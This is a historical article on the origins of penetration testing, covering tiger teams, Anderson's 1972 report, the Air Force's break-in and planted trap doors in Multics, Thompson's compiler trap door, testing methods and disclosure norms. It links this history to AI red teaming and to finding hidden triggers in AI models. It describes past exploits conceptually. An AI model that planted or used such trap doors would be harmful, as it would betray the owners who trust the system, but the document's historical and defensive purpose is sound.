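# Tiger teams, penetration testing and the origins of AI red teaming

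## Why did the US military start attacking its own computers, and what did it conclude?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its flaws. The practice began in the United States in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the armed forces and their contractors started paying groups of experts, known as tiger teams, to defeat the security of their own computers. It later became a trade with written methods and professional bodies. Artificial intelligence companies have since borrowed from it for AI red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI model or product fail, leak information or cause harm in order to learn how it can. The first penetration tests were very successful, but an expert panel that the Air Force commissioned in 1972 doubted that such tests could ever show a system to be secure.

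### Time-sharing and the end of separation

Until the mid-1960s, a computer usually ran one user's job at a time, so if a job used secret data, the staff could treat the whole run as secret. Security was largely physical. *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* (Weissman, 1969) described the traditional protection of a sensitive installation as restricting entry to the computer room and shielding the equipment to contain its electromagnetic radiation.

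Time-sharing ended this arrangement. A time-shared computer keeps several users' programs in main memory at once and switches between them so fast that each user, at a terminal that may be miles away, seems to have the machine to themselves. Only the operating system, the master program that runs the machine, keeps one user's program from reaching another user's data. James P. Anderson, a consultant to the Air Force, wrote that visible manual controls had given way to "logical and intangible program controls" (Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*).

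Anderson argued that the existing protections in time-shared systems could not be relied on to stop deliberate attacks, because designers had built them to keep one user's faulty program from accidentally wrecking another's work. The hardware checked every memory address that a user's program tried to reach, but most machines turned this check off while the operating system was running, because the operating system needed access to all of memory. User programs constantly called on the operating system to read a file or print a line. Anyone who could trick one of these services could use its unrestricted access, and a typical operating system, with 100,000 instructions or more, offered many places to try.

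### From Atlantic City to the Ware Report

According to later historians, a conference at the System Development Corporation (SDC), a government contractor, called for studies of ways to break the protection of time-shared systems in June 1965. The subject reached a wider public in April 1967 at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City, though some popular histories put that session in 1968. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) gives 18 April as the day experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) spoke there publicly about computer security.

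Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, introduced the session. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) treated military security and civilian privacy as versions of the same problem, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might find it worthwhile to concentrate on a computer network. Bernard Peters of the NSA then described safeguards for a machine running several programs at once, and argued that its designers must assume that programs are hostile. A check that fails once in a million random errors protects very well against accidents but is useless against an attacker who can search for the one case that gets through. Edward Glaser's paper at the same conference, *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967), covered a time-sharing system then being developed at the Massachusetts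 Institute of Technology. Glaser conceded that protecting information in systems nobody yet fully understood was a large and intricate problem.

In the same year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, convened a task force under Ware. The task force produced a classified report in 1970. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware (2000) recalled that the report stayed classified until RAND republished it in 1979, and credited it with launching computer security within the Defense Department. Anderson was less positive, though he valued the report's definitions and its account of the problem's scope. He wrote that the task force had found the problem so poorly understood that it could recommend less research than its sponsors had hoped for. He also thought the report might have done some harm by listing criteria for secure hardware and software that were necessary but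 not sufficient.

RAND and SDC ran some of the earliest penetration studies of time-shared systems, trying to break into them, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid RAND and two other laboratories to analyse the security of commercial operating systems. The origin of the name "tiger team" is uncertain. One datable use is in Anderson's report of October 1972, which puts the term in quotation marks, as if it were already slang.

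### The malicious user

That report came out of a contract with the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division. Anderson worked with a panel chaired by Glaser, whose members included Clark Weissman of SDC and two NSA staff. (The panel's Bruce Peters was not the Peters who had spoken in Atlantic City.) Major Roger Schell managed the project for the Air Force. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) focuses on what Anderson called the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who programs the machine to get around its controls.

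The panel considered the defences against outsiders, such as guards and encrypted lines, broadly adequate, but these did nothing about a person who was already logged in. Anderson liked the term partly because it avoided arguments about motive, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee present the same technical problem. Security staff reported informally that shared computers disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper did. They were more worried that an agent with a low clearance, which required little investigation, would find a way to reach data that the clearance didn't cover.

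This fear stood in the way of the multilevel system the Air Force badly wanted, a single computer that would hold data of several classifications and serve users with different clearances at the same time. The logistics and airlift commands each estimated that under one percent of the data in their planned systems was classified, but that fraction determined how the rest had to be handled. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon kept one computer for Top Secret work and ran two more at the Secret level. It bought time on commercial machines for people without clearances, and its outside services cost $40,000 to $50,000 a month in total. It had also built nine vaults for remote terminals at about $50,000 each.

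Anderson's rough estimate was that such workarounds cost the Air Force about $100 million a year. The Air Force spent some $347 million a year on computing, and the panel guessed that workarounds made the average system about 40 percent more expensive than it needed to be, which implies an excess of roughly $100 million. A footnote instead gives the excess as 40 percent of total spending, which would be nearly $140 million.

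### What an attack looked like

Appendix I of the second volume of Anderson's report, on threats and penetration techniques, gives a set of attack types and one worked example. Anderson explained that he wanted readers to see how the problem looks to a penetrator and why simple safeguards fail. He was describing attackers and gave testers no instructions on how to plan or report a test; guides of that kind came later. Popular histories often credit him with a six-step recipe for penetration: look for a weakness, plan a way to use it, try the plan out, take over a communication line that somebody else is using, attack through it, and collect the information. That list is not in the appendix, where one would expect to find it, though its first two steps echo a phrase in the first volume's discussion of costs.

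Some of the flaws were very small. One operating system, when searching for a file, copied its list of users and passwords into memory that it shared with the user's program. If the request was invalid, the system returned an error message but left the list in the shared memory. Several systems disconnected a caller after three wrong passwords, but sending an interrupt while the error message was printing kept the count from advancing, so a program could keep guessing indefinitely.

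The worked example concerned a Honeywell 635 computer running an operating system called GCOS III. Its operators knew the danger and had barred time-sharing users from programming in assembly language, the notation closest to the machine's own instructions. They had also removed file handling and subroutines from the version of FORTRAN that these users could still run. The penetrators found that one ordinary FORTRAN statement would make the computer jump to whatever address a numeric variable contained. They filled a table with machine instructions, used the statement to run them, and then asked the file system for catalogue entries that did not exist. Each time the system refused, it left part of the master list of users and passwords in memory, where the penetrators could read it without leaving a trace.

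Anderson's list also included attacks that begin before the system is running. A trap door, now usually called a backdoor, is hidden code that gives access to anyone who knows its trigger, such as a specific string of characters typed by an accomplice. The panel knew of no case of anyone planting one in a manufacturer's software, but it saw no technical obstacle to doing so, because computer centres installed manufacturers' updates without question.

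### Why the panel distrusted tiger teams

Despite all this, Anderson called the value of tiger teams "questionable" and explained why in only a few sentences.

The result of a tiger team's test depends heavily on its members' skill and experience, so a failure to get in may reflect a weak team as easily as a strong system. Even if a good team finds flaws and the owners repair them, nobody can say that the team found every flaw or that every repair is sound. If the team finds nothing, the owners still can't call the system secure; they can say only that its security is unknown. Anderson added, as a comment on the systems of the day, that no known tiger team had yet failed.

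The second volume applies the same point to certification, the formal decision that a system is fit to hold secrets. Systems that were attacked to see whether they could be certified had generally been denied certification. Anderson wrote that even an unsuccessful attack would not have justified approval, because a large system could always contain a way in that nobody had found, and the manufacturer's next update might open a new one.

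The panel could rely on successful penetrations throughout its case against existing systems without contradicting itself, because one break-in proves that a way in exists. Proving that no way in exists requires knowing something about every possible route, and failed attempts do not provide that knowledge, however many there are. The unbroken record of success is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the passage gives no count of the efforts and covers only those known to the panel, but the argument does not depend on that record.

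The panel also tried to price an attack. The figures below are its estimates for a single type of system.

| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Partly rebuilt | $1.5 to $2.5 million | $100,000 to $200,000 or $250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | "blocked" |

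The third row has two upper figures because the report gives $200,000 in the text and $250,000 in the table. The first two rows have some basis in experience. Anderson estimated from past exercises that someone who knew the system would need at most a month to find and exploit a flaw, and perhaps three months after repairs. According to the second row, half a million dollars of repairs would raise the attacker's costs by only $5,000. The last two rows are closer to guesswork, and "blocked" was a hope about a system that did not yet exist.

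Anderson described a large system, which he did not name, whose owners set out to fix it after a successful penetration. The repairs and testing took six months and 10 to 15 man-years of work, and involved over 250 changes to the operating system. A second penetration exercise then succeeded in less than one man-week. The panel concluded that trying to achieve multilevel security by patching known faults, without a better technical foundation, was futile.

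### The reference monitor

The panel's alternative was to build systems whose security people could establish by analysis. It drew on work by the computer scientists Butler Lampson, Scott Graham and Peter Denning, and its central idea was the reference monitor. One can picture a grid with users and programs down the side and files, devices and other programs along the top. Each cell records what that user or program may do, such as read or write. Whenever a program tries to reach anything, the monitor looks up the cell and permits or refuses the attempt. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this:

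- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It operates on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third condition answers the objection to tiger teams. If all of a system's security lies in one small piece of code, examiners can try to show that this piece is correct instead of searching hundreds of thousands of instructions for an unknown number of flaws. Errors elsewhere then don't matter for security.

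Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III. The Honeywell hardware checked the memory references of user programs but stopped checking while most parts of the operating system ran, which violated the second condition. Even as the monitor itself, the operating system was too large to meet the third condition, because GCOS III and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. He thought the successful penetrations were enough to show that the system did not resist tampering.

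The panel stated most of its proposal's limits. A reference monitor depends on working hardware and on the system identifying its users correctly. It offers no protection if someone plants a trap door in the monitor itself, so the panel wanted cleared staff to write that code in a secure setting. The most serious difficulty was proving the monitor correct. Anderson acknowledged that nobody had yet proved the correctness of a program longer than a few hundred lines, and that even a minimal security system would be ten to a hundred times larger. So in 1972 the panel was proposing a method that might someday rule out flaws, while attacks were already finding them. It asked for about $8 million over six years to build a prototype and recommended basing it on Multics, which Air Force testers would soon be attacking.

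## How did the Air Force break into Multics, and what did it find?

In February 1972 the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division named Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, as a candidate for the shared computer that the Pentagon data centre wanted. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen the system's security, but Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough. That refusal led Major Roger Schell, who managed Anderson's study, and Second Lieutenant Paul Karger to attack Multics to show that it needed the work, according to their 2002 retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*.

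Karger and Schell worked on the evaluation between March 1972 and June 1973, with support from MITRE, a non-profit contractor, and published it as *Multics Security Evaluation* in June 1974. They began with a fairly favourable view of Multics, hypothesising that it was "secureable", meaning that its design was orderly enough for engineers to build a reference monitor into it without changing much that users would notice. They wanted to know how far the existing system fell short of that.

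### Segments and rings

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its partners conceived Multics in 1965 as a computer utility that customers with conflicting interests would share, so protecting users from each other was an aim from the start. But Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history edited by one of the system's developers, quotes a 1965 design paper stating that Multics did not guard against sustained and intelligent espionage.

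Multics stores programs and data in units called segments. The machine keeps a table for each user, with one entry per segment. Each entry records where the segment is and whether the user may read, write or run it. The hardware checks the entry at every access.

Multics also has eight levels of privilege, called rings and numbered 0 to 7. The core of the operating system runs in ring 0 and can access almost everything, while users' programs run in higher-numbered rings and can call ring 0 only through approved entry points. The Honeywell 645, which Karger and Schell attacked, had no hardware for rings, so its software imitated them by keeping eight tables for each user and switching tables whenever a program crossed from one ring to another. The next model, the 6180, had rings in hardware.

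### One flaw of each kind

Karger and Schell had little time for the work, so they set out to find one flaw in each of three areas: the hardware, the software, and the procedures people used to run and maintain the system. The number of flaws they reported therefore doesn't indicate how many the system had.

Before attacking the Multics at MIT, they rehearsed on a second one at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, where a mistake would not alert anyone at MIT. They pointed out in the retrospective that an alarm system at the target would detect at most one isolated oddity, and would have to respond before the intruder erased the evidence.

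The testers began their search for a hardware flaw by checking for broken parts. If the circuit that checks access rights failed, the machine might keep working normally but allow every access. They wrote a program called the subverter, which ran in the background and once a minute attempted an operation that the hardware should block. In 1,100 hours it found no component failures.

While experimenting with it, though, they noticed a sequence of instructions that the 645 ran without checking access rights. The sequence used the "execute" instruction, which tells the processor to run an instruction stored elsewhere, and it worked only if its parts were arranged precisely in memory. This was a design error, so even a machine that was working properly had it. Honeywell told them informally that engineers had introduced the error when they modified machines already in service.

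### A pointer that moves after the check

The software flaw is the easiest of the three to follow. When a user's program asks ring 0 for a service, it often supplies a pointer, which is the address where ring 0 should put the result. Ring 0 is allowed to write in places where the user is not, so a checking routine must first confirm that the user could have written to that address. An attacker could defeat the check as follows:

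1. The attacker supplies a pointer that leads to its target through an intermediate word. The pointer includes a standard hardware option that moves it on to the next word each time a program follows it.
2. The checking routine follows the pointer, arrives somewhere the attacker may write, and approves the request. In following the pointer it has also moved it.
3. The ring 0 service follows the same pointer to deliver its result, and this time arrives somewhere only ring 0 may write.
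4. Ring 0 writes there on the attacker's behalf.

In *Computer Security*, an article for Air Force officers, Schell (1979) explained more simply that the user could change a request after Multics had approved it but before Multics carried it out. MIT happened to close this hole in February 1973 by refusing pointers of that type, so the testers confirmed it at Rome, where an older version was still running.

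Closing one hole left others of the same kind, which programmers now call time-of-check-to-time-of-use errors. In 1973, MIT researchers searched the Multics supervisor for more and, according to Van Vleck, found at least eight that an attacker could exploit. The fix was for ring 0 to make its own copy of any data the user supplied before using it.

The ring hardware of the 6180 helped less than its designers had hoped. Saltzer (1974) reported in *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* that an old version of the compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine instructions, had produced code that copied pointers in a way that could defeat the new hardware check. Over 20 percent of the procedures in ring 0 still used code from that version.

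### What 257 hours bought

The testers used the software flaws to build two small tools, one that could read any word in the system's memory and one that could change it. With these they could do almost anything they wanted on the system.

Multics stored each user's identity in a protected place and treated it as impossible to forge, but the testers could overwrite it with another user's identity and gain that user's access. They also took the file of enciphered passwords. Schell wrote that the team broke the cipher and recovered every password at a large university. The 1974 report described the file as having little value to a penetrator, since anyone who can read and change everything has little need for passwords.

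The testers could also cover their tracks. Auditing on Multics at the time consisted mostly of the date and time each file was last changed, and they wrote a utility that could set these to any value. Schell told this story to rebut people who argued that a computer need not prevent every unauthorised access as long as it recorded it, since an intruder with full control can edit the record.

The whole effort took 257 man-hours, or about six and a half working weeks for one person, and $1,560 of computer time. Anderson's panel had allowed up to a month for a typical system. Karger and Schell considered Multics much better designed than its competitors, yet it did not take much more work to break.

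### The planted trap doors

Karger and Schell expected professional spies to prefer planted code to ordinary bugs, because a trap door keeps working after the owner repairs the flaw that let the spy in. They planted two trap doors to find out whether anyone would notice.

The first trap door was in the 645's software. It responded only to a password, so that users would not trigger it by accident and Honeywell's testers would not find it by chance. Honeywell was phasing out the 645 and never distributed this code.

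They put the second into the development system for the 6180 at MIT, in a routine that changes which rings may use a segment. This one was harmless unless someone changed one instruction. Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the system, and Karger and Schell verified that it had arrived. Their report of June 1974 contained a hint about it, but nobody found it for about another year. By their account, it was discovered during a security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer, when the routine returned an odd error.

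People who worked at the General Motors site remember it somewhat differently in *General Motors Corporation, Detroit MI*, a collection of memories from Brian Henk, Michael Finn, Fred Zemmin and others. Harry Quackenboss recalls a call from Honeywell's laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asking him to type a command that would set a segment's rings to 8, a number outside the allowed range. As he remembers it, the altered routine reported making such changes without making them. Zemmin recalls that the managers were alarmed until the staff explained that General Motors did not build its system from the altered files. Quackenboss calls his memory of the caller fuzzy, and it is not clear who noticed the trap door first.

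Schell's 1979 article describes a single trap door of fewer than 10 instructions among 100,000. In his account, it needed a password and went out to every Multics installation, and Honeywell could not find it even after learning how it worked. This seems to combine the first trap door's password with the second's distribution. The retrospective also mentions distribution to every customer, but the delivery its authors say they checked was the one to the Pentagon. The demonstration is still serious, because a manufacturer shipped code that outsiders had altered and its own checks did not catch the change.

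The password makes the trap door very hard to find by testing. Testers who try many inputs have a fair chance of hitting a flaw that many inputs can trigger, but only one input opens a keyed trap door. An eight-letter key has about 209 billion possibilities, and trying them all at one per second would take more than 6,000 years. People testing AI models for hidden triggers now face the same difficulty. In 2002 Karger and Schell called quality assurance and authorised hacking "utterly useless" against code of this kind, though they agreed that such testing finds other flaws worth repairing. Karger was then at IBM, in a laboratory that did this testing professionally.

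### The trap door in the compiler

If testing cannot find a trap door, the owner might try reading the code. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the Multics source code, the version programmers write and read, so that the Air Force could recompile the whole system. Karger and Schell had planted their trap doors directly in the machine instructions, so recompiling from clean source would have removed them.

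The 1974 report suggested this defence and then explained how to beat it. An attacker could alter the compiler so that it added a trap door whenever it translated the operating system. The compiler would also detect when it was translating a new version of itself and add the same malicious code there, so the attack would survive every upgrade. Karger and Schell described this attack but did not build it.

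In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how he used a compiler to plant a trap door in the Unix login program. First he changed the compiler so that, when it translated the login program, the result would also accept a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted that change, so he added a second one, which inserted both changes whenever the compiler translated its own source. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. Every compiler built from the clean source still contained the trap door.

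Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not write entirely themselves, however carefully they read the source. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, which he cited as "Unknown Air Force Document", and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell sent him their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### The rules they worked under

According to the retrospective, the Air Force bought computer time from MIT and from Honeywell in Phoenix under contracts specifying that the time was for security testing, so that nobody could question whether the work was legal. The testers promised to do no real harm to the systems they attacked. They encrypted their attack programs except when running them, and locked the listings and deciphered passwords in a safe approved for Top Secret papers, although nothing in it was classified. They did not publish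 until the vulnerabilities they described had been fixed.

That last rule was a compromise. The 1974 report criticized managers of penetrated systems for usually suppressing the details, which it said delayed proper solutions and did nothing to deter skilled attackers. But the Multics developers had reason to be careful with flaws they had not yet fixed. When Jerome Saltzer of MIT circulated his list of known holes in February 1974, he sent individually labelled copies to 19 people, including Schell, and asked them not to reproduce it. He wanted time to make the repairs on a schedule instead of in a rush, but he also asked that the list be available to people with a legitimate need for it.

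It is less clear that the second trap door followed these rules. Karger and Schell wrote that they left no trap doors behind when the analysis ended, yet this one was still there a year after their report came out. They had disarmed it, which is presumably why they did not count it. But the contracts they described were for computer time at MIT and Phoenix, and the altered code later reached organisations that were not party to those contracts. For several years afterwards, when the MIT machine crashed without explanation, people there asked the two men whether a forgotten trap door might be the cause.

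### Did the testers have an unfair advantage?

According to one rumor, the break-ins had worked only because Karger and Schell had special access. Both had worked on the Multics development team at MIT, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate. They replied that they had left months before anyone thought of the evaluation, and that they used no privileged accounts on the machines they attacked at MIT and Phoenix. Both sites routinely sold computer time, and any user at MIT could read the Multics source code. They did have privileged accounts at Rome and the Pentagon, but used them to rehearse attacks and confirm that the trap door had arrived.

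This answers the charge about accounts, but not the milder objection that the two men knew Multics far better than a stranger would. Schell had written his doctoral thesis about Multics, and Karger his student thesis. Any user could exploit the flaws, but the work took 257 hours for two people who already understood the system. A foreign intelligence service starting from nothing would have needed longer, though it could also have devoted more time to the work.

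### The verdict and what came of it

Karger and Schell judged that Multics was not secure enough for open use, where people without clearances could also log in. They thought it acceptable for Secret and Top Secret work in what they called a benign environment, where every user had a clearance. They also considered it a good base for a secure system if engineers rebuilt it around a small security kernel, the code that would act as the reference monitor. Ring 0 contained about 44,000 lines in 1974, far too many to prove correct.

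Honeywell announced in a press release that the Air Force had found some problems in Multics, that Honeywell had fixed them all, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system. The Air Force had not certified it. When the testers turned to the new 6180, they made the operator's console print a quotation from the release. Schell recalled that the team got into the new machine at Honeywell's Phoenix plant through a flaw that the earlier repairs had created.

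The evaluation convinced doubters that Multics needed improvement. Honeywell added controls that labelled data by classification and users by clearance, and included them in the standard product for all customers. The Pentagon data centre eventually installed six Multics machines. Two held data at more than one classification level, and everyone who used a machine that held classified data had a clearance.

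Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began designing a kernel for a rebuilt Multics. Prototypes suggested that the redesign could shrink ring 0 by about half but would make the system noticeably slower. In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the Air Force's computer security work, including this project, and the new design never reached the product.

In the 1980s the government's National Computer Security Center began grading commercial systems on a scale from D up to A1, and Honeywell submitted Multics for class B2. As part of the evaluation, a team spent February to July 1984 trying to break in. They found five flaws that each allowed a complete takeover, although Olin Sibert, one of the team's members, had been confident that they would find nothing serious. Sibert described the flaws as simple coding mistakes that were easy to correct, much as Saltzer had described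 the holes on his list ten years earlier. Both men were probably right about the individual flaws, but people kept finding new ones.

Honeywell made the corrections, and Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985. The next class, B3, would have required Honeywell to move everything unrelated to security out of ring 0, work that the Air Force had stopped in 1976.

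## How did penetration testing become a method and a profession?

*Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974), published the same year as Karger and Schell's attack on Multics, described the existing techniques for judging the security of system software as "quite primitive". Mostly, people read through the code by hand looking for weaknesses, so the result depended on who was reading. Anderson had made the same complaint about tiger teams. The System Development Corporation (SDC) tried to reduce that dependence by giving its testers a procedure. Clark Weissman, a member of Anderson's panel, described it in a 1973 company paper, and Richard Linde presented it at a national conference in 1975.

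### The flaw hypothesis method

SDC's testers treated every suspected weakness as a hypothesis to confirm or reject, so they called their procedure the flaw hypothesis methodology. Weissman (1995) explained it for the US Navy in the *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, after it had been in use for twenty years.

The testers first agree on a plan with the system's owner. It fixes the version under test, which nobody may change during the work, and whether the imagined attacker is an outsider or someone who can already run programs on the machine. It also specifies when to stop, for instance after a set number of flaws or hours. In practice, Weissman wrote, most tests end when the money runs out. The work then has four stages:

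1. **Generation.** The team studies the design and the code, then meets to propose ways the system might fail. Good sources of ideas include flaws in similar systems, vague parts of the design, and places where two components meet and no one person was responsible for the join. Each suspicion goes on its own sheet.
2. **Confirmation.** The team ranks the sheets by how likely the flaw is, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to check. Members settle most cases at a desk, by reasoning through the code. They run a live test when a flaw is too complex or too dependent on timing to settle on paper.
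3. **Generalisation.** For each confirmed flaw, the team asks what caused it and whether the same cause has produced others. In one IBM system, testers traced a simple coding error to a shared template that had copied it into many parts of the code.
4. **Elimination.** The team recommends repairs. Where a repair is impractical, it suggests outside precautions, such as admitting only users with higher clearances.

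Generalisation is the main difference between the method and patching holes as they turn up, because testers use each confirmed flaw to work out where else to look. Testers also learned to combine individually harmless flaws into one serious attack, a technique they called beading.

Weissman gave typical figures for systems not designed to withstand hostile attack. Four people working for six months would write about 1,000 sheets, check the 400 most promising and confirm 50 to 100 flaws, or roughly one flaw per one to two person-weeks. He advised against longer projects because the work exhausted people.

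Weissman also thought testers should look for flaws rather than "booty". He objected to contests to reach a target file because building and debugging one break-in takes time that the team could spend finding more flaws. In one such contest in the early 1980s, a government agency that considered its system well protected challenged a team to reach a dummy file within a week. The team had effective control of the operating system within an hour. A mistake in the code it had inserted then set off a runaway print job in front of the agency's observer. The agency called off the contest, persuaded that it needed a serious assessment.

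Weissman accepted Anderson's point that no such test can prove a system secure. He claimed only that a test can put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. The sheets also help, because they record what the team examined and rejected, and an owner learns more from a failed break-in by knowing what the team tried. In UC Davis' *Computer and Information Security* (2025), students are still taught that a study is useful because of its documentation and conclusions, not because the attempt succeeded or failed.

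### Twelve students and the Michigan Terminal System

A graduate class at the University of Michigan tried the method on the university's own time-sharing system, which had about 25,000 authorised accounts and often served more than 250 terminal users at once. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, 1980) reported the results.

The university's Computing Center invited the attack. Its staff intended the system to be secure even against people who had read its code, so they gave the twelve students the code and lectured them on the system's internals. The rules excluded physical entry, tricking the staff and interfering with administrative procedures. The students were to act as knowledgeable users without special privileges and try to read or change files closed to them. Crashing the system was a secondary goal.

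None of the students had formal experience of penetration, so they took their procedure from Linde and Weissman. After several weeks of study, they split into three groups under a student manager, each responsible for part of the system. They wrote a report on every suspected flaw, whether or not it was confirmed.

The plan changed when the students discovered early on that they could make some trusted routines write to an area of memory that was off limits to users' programs. For each job, the system kept a record there of the user's identity, privileges and charges. The students used the same kind of time-of-check-to-time-of-use error that Karger and Schell had exploited in Multics.

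The students then worked out which of the system's protections depended on which others. They found that an attacker who could change one particular bit in the protected area could switch off everything else. From then on all three groups looked for other ways to reach that area and ignored any attack that required control of the system to begin with. They considered this map of dependencies the most important part of the study.

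The class took complete control of the system a number of times, always by getting trusted routines to write into the protected area or by getting the system to run a user's code with the system's privileges. Every direct attack on the file system failed. The students also found passwords in memory that any user could read, a bug that could crash the machine, and ways to get free computer time. One flaw leaked outside the team during the project, which made the students more careful. By the time they published, the known flaws were gone.

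Hebbard and colleagues concluded that the system gave its users excellent security, because an intensive effort had found only a few critical flaws. But they wrote that they were finding flaws at an increasing rate until time ran out. If a team is still finding flaws faster when the semester ends, its total reflects the length of the semester more than the number of flaws left.

### What the Orange Book required

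In 1983 the Defense Department published its criteria for grading the security of commercial systems, known as the Orange Book after its cover. Multics later earned its B2 rating under these criteria, which combined penetration testing with the kind of analysis Anderson's panel had wanted. For the higher classes, the manufacturer had to supply a formal model of the security policy and evidence that the design followed it. For A1, that evidence included formal verification. Government evaluators then tested the product by trying to break into it.

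The criteria included guidelines on how much testing each division needed, and they expected testers to know the flaw hypothesis method or an equivalent.

| Division | Smallest team | Tests of the team's own design | Duration | Minimum hands-on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 people | 5 | 1 to 3 months | 20 hours in total |
| B | 3 people | 15 | 2 to 4 months | 30 hours per person |
| A | 3 people | 25 | 3 to 6 months | 50 hours per person |

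A product could qualify for class B3 only if testing found no design flaws and at most a few correctable coding flaws, and if the evaluators were reasonably confident that few flaws remained. The manufacturer had to correct every flaw the testers found, and the testers then had to test again. A penetration test could therefore disqualify a product from a class, but a product that passed still needed the design evidence to qualify.

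Weissman wrote that the criteria required penetration testing only for class B2 and above, because the lower classes were for benign environments and attacks on them would always succeed. But the guidelines called for evaluators of division C products to design at least five tests meant to get around the controls. Weissman may have meant that these products didn't have to withstand a full attack.

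Few manufacturers attempted the higher classes. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, counting repeat evaluations of the same product, and only 15 were at B2 or above. Lipner attributes this largely to weak demand from both government and other customers. In the late 1990s, a new industry of people who looked for flaws in commercial products showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". This is stronger evidence against the evaluation programme as it worked in practice than against the idea of combining attack with design analysis, because most of the products had aimed for classes that didn't require much resistance to attack.

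### Breaking in for a fee

By then system administrators had a more immediate problem with intruders on the internet. On 2 December 1993 Dan Farmer of Sun Microsystems and Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology posted a long guide, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* (Farmer and Venema, 1993), to a public discussion group. They listed organisations whose machines they had seen intruders enter, including NASA, MIT and the National Computer Security Center, which ran the Orange Book evaluations. They proposed to examine a site as a potential intruder would and show why each weakness mattered. An administrator could do this without a contract, a team or six months of work. In 1995 they released SATAN, a free program that automated many such checks, and critics objected that intruders could run it too.

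According to eWeek's *Big Blue Hacker for Hire* (2001), by April 2001 IBM was breaking into its top customers' systems for a fee and offering a subscription for further work. IBM called the service ethical hacking. In *Ethical hacking*, Palmer (2001) wrote that his teams tried to establish what an intruder could see on the client's systems, what the intruder could do with that information, and whether anyone at the client would notice. Some audit firms were then paying high salaries to people known mainly for their criminal records, but IBM had a rule against hiring former criminal hackers because clients had to trust the testers with everything they found.

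Written standards followed. Pete Herzog published a free manual, *The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, in December 2000. By the 2003 edition (Herzog, 2003), he had added rules of ethics and a structure for rules of engagement, the agreed limits of a test. His institute also certified individual testers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology drafted a guideline that, according to SC Media's *standardizing penetration testing*, divided a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

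The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard made penetration testing compulsory for many businesses. Card companies impose the standard by contract on firms that handle card data. Its current version, 4.0.1, requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network at least once a year and after any significant change. Firms must fix the exploitable flaws and then have the test repeated to confirm the fixes.

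### Permission, scope and repair

Most of the rules in a modern contract address problems that the early testers faced. Karger and Schell had made sure that their contracts covered the attacks on Multics, and written permission matters even more for a commercial tester. In his 2001 paper, Palmer called the contractual agreement a "get out of jail free card". In *'Hacking is a felony'*, Palmer (2004) defined hacking as unauthorised use of computers, a crime in most countries, and distinguished it from work that an organisation requests under contract.

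The agreement also sets the scope, meaning which machines the testers may attack, how and when. Weissman recommended testing a separate copy of the system, since a successful attack can crash a machine or destroy files. Commercial testers often have to work on the live system, so they agree in advance on whom to call if something breaks.

The hardest term to settle was who pays for repairs. Weissman described a standing dispute in which the government regarded security as something the supplier had promised in its bid, while suppliers replied that they could not set a price on an open-ended search for flaws by somebody else. In the contracts Weissman knew of, testing came before acceptance if the government was reimbursing the supplier's costs, and after acceptance if the price was fixed. Many commercial tests end with a report and leave the repairs to the client, which is why the card standard's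 requirement to retest is useful.

### Outsiders and the law

All these testers worked for the owner or the manufacturer, and they usually kept quiet about what they found. Weissman told testers never to make their results public, because a leak could kill a product. The National Bureau of Standards' *NBSIR 76-1041*, a 1976 report on operating system security, left out many details to keep more people from learning how to break in.

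That policy gave manufacturers little reason to hurry. In the 1990s independent researchers, annoyed by slow repairs, began publishing full details of flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. This put pressure on manufacturers but also informed attackers. Coordinated disclosure was the compromise, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after a repair or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, which the Pentagon's research agency had set up after a worm spread across the internet in 1988, adopted a standard deadline of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days in 2014.

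Some organisations also began to offer bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. In 1995 Netscape offered rewards to people who found bugs in a test version of its web browser, and other companies later ran permanent programmes. In 2016 the Pentagon ran Hack the Pentagon, a bounty for a limited set of public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and the Pentagon accepted 138 of their reports as valid and new. The owner of a system pays for results rather than time under a bounty, so it can attract many people with different skills. But the owner has less control over which parts of the system they examine, and does not learn what unsuccessful participants tried.

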